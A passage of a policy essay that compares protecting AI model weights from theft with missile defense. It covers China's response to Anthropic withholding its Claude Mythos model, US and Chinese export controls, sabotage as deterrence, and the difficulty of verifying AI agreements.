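Both statements can be true, because AI may speed up some tasks enormously but the whole process only a little. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and people do the other half at their usual speed, research goes 1.8 times as fast. To triple the overall speed, AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work, even if it did its share instantly. Writing code is only part of developing a model, which also involves choosing experiments, waiting for results and deciding what they mean.

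Outside tests give only indirect evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs. But Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored higher than an earlier trend for such models predicted, which either faster research or more chips could explain. A foreign government trying to judge how much an American lead is worth has even less evidence, because any large speed-up would probably appear first in models that the laboratories have not released.

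## How China responded when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale, fearing that customers would misuse its ability to find and exploit software flaws. China's reaction to this American model, which its companies could not buy, is the closest real test so far of whether a rival reads limits on a leading AI model as a bid for dominance. The test is imperfect because Anthropic restricted who could use the model, which would not stop a spy from stealing the weights, and because the model's hacking ability was alarming in itself.

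### What Anthropic and Washington restricted

Mythos Preview could find flaws that a program's developers did not know about and write working attacks on them. Goldstein reports in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Anthropic had found thousands of these flaws, and 99 percent of them were still open to attack when it announced the model.

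Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a group of organizations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions in translation, lists Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the members. No Chinese company was on the list. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, though this does not seem to have stopped them, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Mythos Preview had no public service through which these companies could gain access.

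In June the US government added its own restrictions. An executive order of June 2 provided for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a Mythos model whose safeguards passed risky requests to an older model. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for security professionals. The ban applied to them "whether inside or outside the United States," as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

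The Stimson Center traces the order to a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 26 the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), and on June 30 it withdrew the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had also covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in partner countries. If the government had mainly wanted to hold China back, it would have had little reason to exclude these people.

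Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. In the same interview, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), he also explained how the United States could stay ahead of China. A reader in Beijing could take either aim as the real reason for the curbs.

### Officials and state writers

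People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg for an August report that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos against China (The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The same people said officials questioned why Anthropic was denying China the model for normal purposes. In July, two people who knew about Beijing's talks with technology companies had described the same fear of attack to Reuters (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

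These accounts are better evidence than public statements, since the officials were not addressing an audience. They could still be deliberate leaks, because Xi Jinping and President Trump were due to meet on September 24.

Selling China the model would have settled the complaint about access but eased only part of the fear. Chinese companies could have used the model to repair their own software, but American agencies would still have had it.

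Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute in Beijing, made the plainest accusation of a bid for dominance. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), which appeared on June 4, eight days before the American ban on foreign users, called Glasswing an "exclusive AI club" and an attempt "to preserve technological leadership through closed monopolization." Li argued that models able to break into banks, power grids and military systems would give the leading country a near-monopoly of digital power. Li concluded that China needed technology under its own control and would be in grave danger if it lost access to advanced models, computing power and technical standards at the same time.

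Li Yan's accusation is close to the suspicion that export controls and secure weights would form a single policy of keeping China behind, although Li Yan was writing about access and never mentions the theft of weights. The essay also recommends China's own proposals for governing AI, so it is advocacy as well as analysis. A writer at a state institute could have made much the same accusation about the chip controls.

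Most of the harsher statements came later and were not about Mythos. On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, set conditions for AI talks with the United States. It demanded a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition," and said Washington was trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into global rules. Bloomberg says the account often signals official thinking.

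On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

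*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in his essay of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to preserve the American lead. The next day Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins." Missile defense planners usually denied that they were seeking superiority, so their rivals had to infer that aim from what they built. In this case the Americans said openly that they wanted to stay ahead, so China's suspicion in September is weak evidence of how it would have read the limits on Mythos alone.

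State writers also questioned Anthropic's motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that a technology company was advising the American government on how to contain China, and noted that Anthropic had advertised for "geopolitical analysts." After the June ban, an article from Fudan University looked for the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy statements.

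Some officials treated the technology as dangerous no matter who owned it. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan. In a July speech in Shanghai, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

### Security companies, laboratories and users

Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC made the most specific complaint about exclusion, in commentary included in ChinaTalk's April collection. Chinese banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing members would learn of the flaws early and fix them, while Chinese companies would have to find and patch them unaided, which would cost more and leave the companies exposed for longer.

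This part of the Chinese reaction most resembles the fear of a missile shield. The United States would have an unusually good means of attack and networks that had already been repaired, so China could do less damage by hacking back. The IDC analysts do not draw this conclusion. The advantage would be partly temporary, because anyone can install a fix for open-source software once its maintainers publish it.

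Others in the industry saw a chance to increase sales. In April, China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, said the arrival of such models brought both pressure and opportunity, and predicted that leading Chinese firms with their own security models would benefit. By May, the security company NSFOCUS had published a *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) that opens with an overview of what Mythos can do. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security firm 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. He may well believe this, but his company is also a major supplier to the Chinese government.

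American restrictions also gave Chinese AI developers a selling point. After the June shutdown, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that these developers could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper.

Mythos seems to have changed one laboratory's plans directly. DeepSeek had relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and taken no outside money until it raised $7.4 billion, the largest first fundraising by any Chinese startup. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa that the preview of Mythos had prompted him to raise the money. This is the best evidence that the announcement made a Chinese developer race harder, but it does not show whether Liang feared American dominance or simply saw that the next generation of models would cost more.

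Chinese technology writers and users were much calmer in April. ChinaTalk describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem." Some people called Claude the "anti-China AI," but programmers kept using it and felt no pressure to stop. A columnist at the tech outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher joked that half the people in the business should jump into a river, but thought it made sense to let large companies fix their systems first.

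The outlet Founder Park was more cynical, remarking that "collecting protection money makes money too." It also predicted something the officials did not mention, that lagging labs would lose the chance to distill the best American models and would struggle even to find out how those models worked.

Chinese engineers were much angrier by September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Online comments overwhelmingly supported him. Liu objected to a permanent monopoly, which is the fear the missile defense comparison predicts. But he wrote the post five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos and one day after Amodei's essay. If the restriction alone had been enough to cause the anger, it should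 have shown up in April. Zhang attributes the anger to a growing belief that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

### What Beijing did

Some of China's steps to protect its own AI industry probably had nothing to do with Mythos. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders. Mythos was at most a few weeks old then, and the order was about a foreign company buying Chinese technology. In early June the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

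The talks that Reuters reported in July fit the timing better. Over the previous month, the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials discussed making it an offense under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology. They also considered limiting who could fund AI startups. The scope was undecided, and The Straits Times could not establish when or whether the restrictions would take effect.

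At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had suggested how such a system might work. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay off the public market or inside China.

In public, the government was still promoting openness. On July 9, soon after the Reuters report, a spokeswoman called open-source and accessible AI "humanity's common asset," according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026* (2026). A week later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close government scrutiny. Z.ai had done the same with GLM-5.2, which rivaled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, according to Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026).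 If Beijing had greatly feared hacking models, it would have had good reason to stop both releases. Either it did not think these models were dangerous enough to block, or it cared more about winning users abroad.

Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chance that Beijing would keep a Chinese model secret once it fully matched Mythos, and their estimates ranged from 10 to 45 percent. One argued that secrecy would appeal to the security services because they would bear the harm from hacking, while the benefits of openness are spread widely.

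On October 16 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. It took public comments until November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licenses.

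The ministry said the controls were partly intended to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Anthropic had given a similar reason for withholding Mythos, but it kept outsiders from using its model, while Beijing would let foreigners keep using Chinese models and hold the restricted technology in China. Together with the proposed penalties for theft, the Chinese controls are closer to weight security than Glasswing was.

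According to The Business Times, Chinese officials were preparing countermeasures to use if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, such as sanctions or a restricted-entity listing for American developers. They planned nothing immediate against Anthropic. The American threat they had in mind concerned distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions after the release of Kimi K3, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in return. The ministry's July 27 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), defended distillation as a widespread practice in both countries.

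Sanctions would barely hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China, so The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* calls them "a signal, not a blow." It adds that in June China had put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. It was normal for the two governments to threaten to answer one listing with another.

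Chinese companies grew warier during the same weeks. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that several declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. But the advisers had arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

China and the United States also cooperated. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This counts against the idea that Beijing saw Mythos as an emergency. Beijing may still have feared American dominance, since the Soviet Union feared SDI even while negotiating over it.

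### How to tell the explanations apart

China's behavior fits at least five explanations, and several could be true at once. As with THAAD, outsiders may be unable to tell whether China's complaints reflect sincere fear or are made because they are useful.

| Explanation | Evidence for it so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that the American lead will become permanent | Li Yan's essay, DeepSeek's fundraising | A state-funded crash program, or a sharp reaction when an American company secures its weights |
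| Fear of the hacking ability | Private worries of officials | Officials relaxing once Chinese companies have repaired their software |
| Imitation of the United States | Talks on access during the American ban | Chinese rules that loosen when American ones do |
| Bargaining | Countermeasures that depend on American action | An offer to drop the export controls in exchange for something |
| Ordinary protection of secrets | The Manus order, controls on other industries | Similar rules for technologies that the United States leaves alone |

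Ordinary protection explains the October proposal best. The 23 AI technologies are part of a revision that covers 40, and the other 17 include cell therapies and solar power, which Mythos could not have prompted China to add. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the October rules than for the July talks, because a government copying Washington's June order would have cut off foreign users, and the proposal specifically avoids doing that.

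Fear of Mythos's hacking ability explains the private alarm in China in July and August. Most of that alarm would have arisen even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, because the American government could still have used it against China. The alarm would have been weaker if Anthropic had withheld an equally advanced model that was good only at, say, chemistry. That would be a cleaner test, because any Chinese alarm would have to come from the restriction or from the lead itself.

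The United States could also learn something by offering a partial remedy, as Wu and Li Bin proposed for THAAD with the Green Pine radar. Anthropic could keep Mythos to itself but send Chinese companies prompt reports of the flaws it finds in software they use. If Chinese officials mainly feared for their networks, they should welcome this. If they mainly feared a lasting American lead, they would take the reports and go on complaining, and companies would still hurry to build a Chinese Mythos. (The second result would be ambiguous, because a company might want its own Mythos just to sell it.)

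None of these tests would show how China regards weight security, because a state can lose access to a model and still hope to steal it. The direct evidence would be a change in Chinese behavior after an American laboratory reached SL4 or SL5 while selling its models as before. Chinese intelligence might attempt more thefts before the deadline, or Beijing might raise the subject in the new dialogue. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard came out a month before Mythos, but neither Li Yan nor the IDC analysts mention it or the protection of weights. They may not have considered the subject, may have assumed that Chinese spies would get in anyway, or may have thought it unwise to complain publicly about losing the chance to steal.

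## Where the comparison with missile defense fails

Nobody has seen how China would react if an American company secured the weights of its AI models against theft, so forecasts have to rely on the comparison with missile defense. Most of the differences between the two should make weight security less alarming to a rival than missile defense. But an AI model can do things that no interceptor can, which could make protecting it more alarming.

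### Blocking retaliation and blocking theft

A missile shield takes away something the rival already has. The Soviet Union relied on its missiles for its safety, and a good enough American shield would have made them useless. Securing AI models against theft only stops a rival from taking someone else's models. The rival keeps its own models, chips and nuclear weapons.

Measures against the theft of AI technology are also harder to protest in public than missile defense is. China defends distillation as normal practice, but its officials have discussed making such theft a national security offense, so Beijing can hardly claim a general right to steal the technology.

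A defender of the analogy could answer that it never depended much on rights. Moscow feared losing the ability to destroy American cities even though no law entitled it to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor and that sabotaging its project is self-defense. They expect governments to eventually accept this view, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument for sabotage applies even more easily to theft, because theft destroys nothing.

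This answer deals well with fear but poorly with bargaining. In 1972 each government could tell its public that both sides had accepted the same limits on their own weapons. An American president would find it much harder to ask Congress to leave the country's most valuable technology within reach of Chinese spies.

### Theft and sabotage

RAND's security levels cover only theft, so a company could reach the highest one and still be easy to disrupt.

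Theft brings the thief up to the leader's level, while sabotage slows the leader and so helps all of its competitors. Sabotage is more useful to a country like Russia because it doesn't require the chips needed to run a stolen model. It works best before a model is finished, since bombing a data center delays the next model but does not erase one whose weights are stored elsewhere.

Delaney lists ways in which China could delay American AI, starting with the mildest:

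1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. Covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage power connections
3. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of targets
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics across much of the country

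Protecting weights from theft makes only the first of these harder, and it doesn't always do that. For example, limiting how fast data can leave the network slows a thief, who has to copy out a very large file, but does little against a saboteur, who may only need to send in a small one. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company lets out no more than 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. A 1-megabyte malicious program could arrive in a second. Cutting the network off from the outside world, as SL5 requires, would hinder both theft and sabotage.

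Weight security therefore leaves most of the deterrent behind MAIM in place, which makes it less threatening than a missile shield. But at the highest security level, it would also hinder hacking, the kind of sabotage least likely to start a war.

Defenders of MAIM worry more about secrecy, because security measures that prevent theft also make a project harder to observe. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, lists "heavily securitized projects that are harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the changes that could weaken mutual vulnerability. AI Frontiers describes two mistakes that could follow. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or they might miss an important new model design and do nothing until it was too late. The essay adds that spying to monitor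 a project is hard to separate from spying to steal from it, so a company cannot easily allow monitoring while preventing theft.

Visibility is already poor, however, and better security would make it worse. One of the first limits of the nuclear analogy, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, is that great powers may not recognize the last threshold before superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though the company had no known SL5 protection.

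MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress at all. If it could not, stealing the leader's weights would be the best remaining defense for a state that is behind, and securing those weights would hurt that state more than if sabotage worked.

### A lead that takes effect slowly

A nuclear first strike would be over within hours, and both governments know roughly what it would do. A country with an AI lead first has to turn that lead into something it can threaten others with. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that if an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train an army to use the drones. That work gives rivals time to respond.

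Fearon also doubts that any AI could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A first strike on a large nuclear force would need many things to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear weapons across the border, as traffickers do with drugs. If Fearon is right, a secure AI lead could make a rival poorer and weaker but could not disarm it.

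A lead may also be lost for reasons other than theft. In a paper on resilience, RAND suggests that a country that is not first to develop advanced AI could pull ahead later if it manages the risks better. And a country that could defeat any rival might decide not to. Delaney notes that confronting China could reduce the United States' trade and divert resources from its own growth, and that a few surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy American cities.

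*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers two countries, one of which is permanently behind. The country behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to attack if they arrive abruptly.

The country that is behind will not know whether its rival's lead is ordinary or decisive. Suppose it would lose 20 points if the lead were ordinary and 200 if it were decisive. Suppose also that a sabotage attack would be sure to remove the lead, but that the country would lose 50 points to retaliation. If *q* is the chance that the lead is decisive, the country loses 20 + 180*q* points on average by waiting, which is more than 50 whenever *q* is above about 17 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, *q* has to be above about 44 percent before attacking is better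 than waiting. With these invented numbers, a government could attack even if it thought the lead was probably ordinary, but doubts about whether sabotage works would make it much more patient.

Karl Mueller argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. This is the best reason to keep the analogy, because the Soviet Union also spent years preparing for an American shield that never existed. Slow progress gives a rival more time to adapt, but it also gives that rival more time to misjudge what others can do. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are guessing about each other's abilities.

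### Counting interceptors and inspecting security

Most security measures are invisible to rivals, so they probably provoke less than a radar does. Satellites could count the launchers around Moscow, but they cannot show whether a company requires two people to approve every transfer of its model weights. The Chinese writers who discussed Mythos in most detail, for instance, did not mention the SL5 draft.

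The same invisibility would make limits on security very hard to verify. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no AI company would go beyond SL3. To check this, inspectors would have to learn how each company's network was built, who could enter and where data could leave, which is also what a thief would want to know. The company could tighten its software security again as soon as the inspectors left. A rival could check compliance by breaking in, but would not want to admit it.

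Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's military and commercial uses are so hard to separate that inspectors who studied a model's algorithms and training data could learn secrets about both, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

It is easier to verify where data centers are and what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections, security cameras and suppliers' records. Inspectors could check building designs for hidden rooms, and might be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to be using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. But they would struggle to find a data center hidden underwater or otherwise well concealed.

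Some of these methods would work even at a very secure site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices built into a data center's hardware that could confirm compliance with agreed rules. A military data center could disconnect from all outside networks and release only short statements that it was complying with an agreement, such as a limit on the size of the models it trains. It could then be secure against theft while still showing rivals some of what they need to know. However, the devices would reveal nothing about data centers that lacked them, so a race could continue there in secret.

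Another idea is to repeat part of a developer's computations in a data center that both countries trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that building one might take years of joint work. Each government would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia or TSMC, had put a hidden flaw in the chips. Processors with open designs would be easier to trust but are far slower than the best AI hardware.

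Missile defense also had invisible parts, such as the THAAD radar's software. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty dealt with such problems by limiting large radars, which take years to build and are easy to spot. Governments might similarly limit underground data centers. This would restrict protection from bombs more effectively than protection from theft, because a building with excellent network security can look much like any other data center.

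Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to make military technology easier to recognize. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their long-range missiles in hardened silos and left their space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart. The leading states and companies could agree to run military AI on separate networks and different hardware. A rival would then know more about what a secure project was for, but not about how secure it was.

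### Protection that serves other purposes

Countries don't build nationwide missile shields to make money, but RAND notes that AI companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. They would have that reason even if the United States and China were allies, so a rival learns little about American intentions from ordinary security at these companies.

Companies will pay to keep out criminals and competitors, but they would probably need Washington's help to reach SL5, and China could reasonably see that help as national policy. Private ownership also makes reassurance harder. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential to a nervous rival, but he observes that companies looking for investment have strong reasons to oversell it and are heard much more widely than the government.

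Securing a model's weights can also protect the rival. An American missile shield does not protect people in Shanghai, but they are safer if an American company keeps a dangerous model from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with keeping track of the materials for nuclear bombs, which serves rival states as well as allies. Fearon points out that if AI let anyone make and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He hopes that the United States and China will cooperate against this danger, as the Americans and Soviets did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

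The common interest in keeping models from terrorists is a reason to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 as terrorists' tools improve, but not to keep out the most capable states. Chinese companies also publish the weights of models that are only a few months behind the best American ones, so a terrorist who cannot steal the newest model can download one of these instead. As long as Beijing allows these releases, it probably sees less benefit in American security than Fearon's argument suggests.

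### What the protected model can do

A missile interceptor has little use beyond intercepting missiles, but an AI model might help its owner design better weapons for both attack and defense. A rival could therefore fear that a single model would help its owner both launch a first strike and block the retaliation.

Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines, which survive a first strike because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Navies would still be building submarines whose plans assumed that sensing would improve at the old pace.

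Hiding warheads at sea is one of the cheapest ways to defeat a shield, so better sensors for finding submarines could be worse for a rival than more interceptors. For example, a state might have 250 warheads in silos and 50 on submarines, and face a first strike that destroys 90 percent of the silos and a shield that stops 25 warheads. It would have 75 warheads left after the strike, and 50 would get through the shield. If the attacker learned to find and sink 80 percent of the submarines, 35 warheads would be left and 10 would get through, or none if AI also doubled the shield's capacity.

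A defender of the analogy would call this a difference of degree. The Soviets judged SDI together with America's offensive missiles, and some feared that its lasers could attack targets on the ground. Fearon's delays apply here too, since somebody has to build and test the sensors before a navy can rely on them. A rival with good AI of its own might also find better ways to hide its submarines.

The most capable models may also help build their successors, which an interceptor cannot do. A rival can weaken a shield over time by adding warheads and decoys. But if a secure model speeds up its owner's research enough, the rival may fall further behind each month, which makes waiting more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for this.

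The ABM Treaty offers a partial answer, because it restricted what a country would need to expand its defenses quickly but allowed each side limited defenses. An agreement on AI could likewise restrict automated AI research but leave companies free to guard their weights. It would need verification that works inside secure data centers, which no country has used yet.

A lead that rests on secret techniques may also erode without theft. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much internet security, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published the same idea. A rival's AI might likewise rediscover a laboratory's secret methods, and in less time.

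### The missile cases and weight security compared

| | Nationwide shields (ABM systems, SDI, Golden Dome) | THAAD radar in South Korea | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | A country's people, leaders and forces | South Korea and the American bases there | The file that holds a model's abilities |
| What the rival loses | Some of its power to retaliate after a first strike | Perhaps some secrecy about its missiles and decoys | A fast way to catch up, but not most means of sabotage |
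| Cheap counters | Decoys, better-hidden missiles, attacks on satellites and radars | Different routes for missile tests | Distillation if the model is on sale, leaked insights if it is not |
| Visibility | Launchers and large radars are easy to count, but their quality is uncertain | The radar is visible, but its software and true range are not | Some buildings are visible, but most measures are not |
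| Scope for agreement | Good in 1972, with no limits in force now | Assurances about further deployments in 2017 | Poor for limits on security, better for keeping models from terrorists and for rules on how states use AI |
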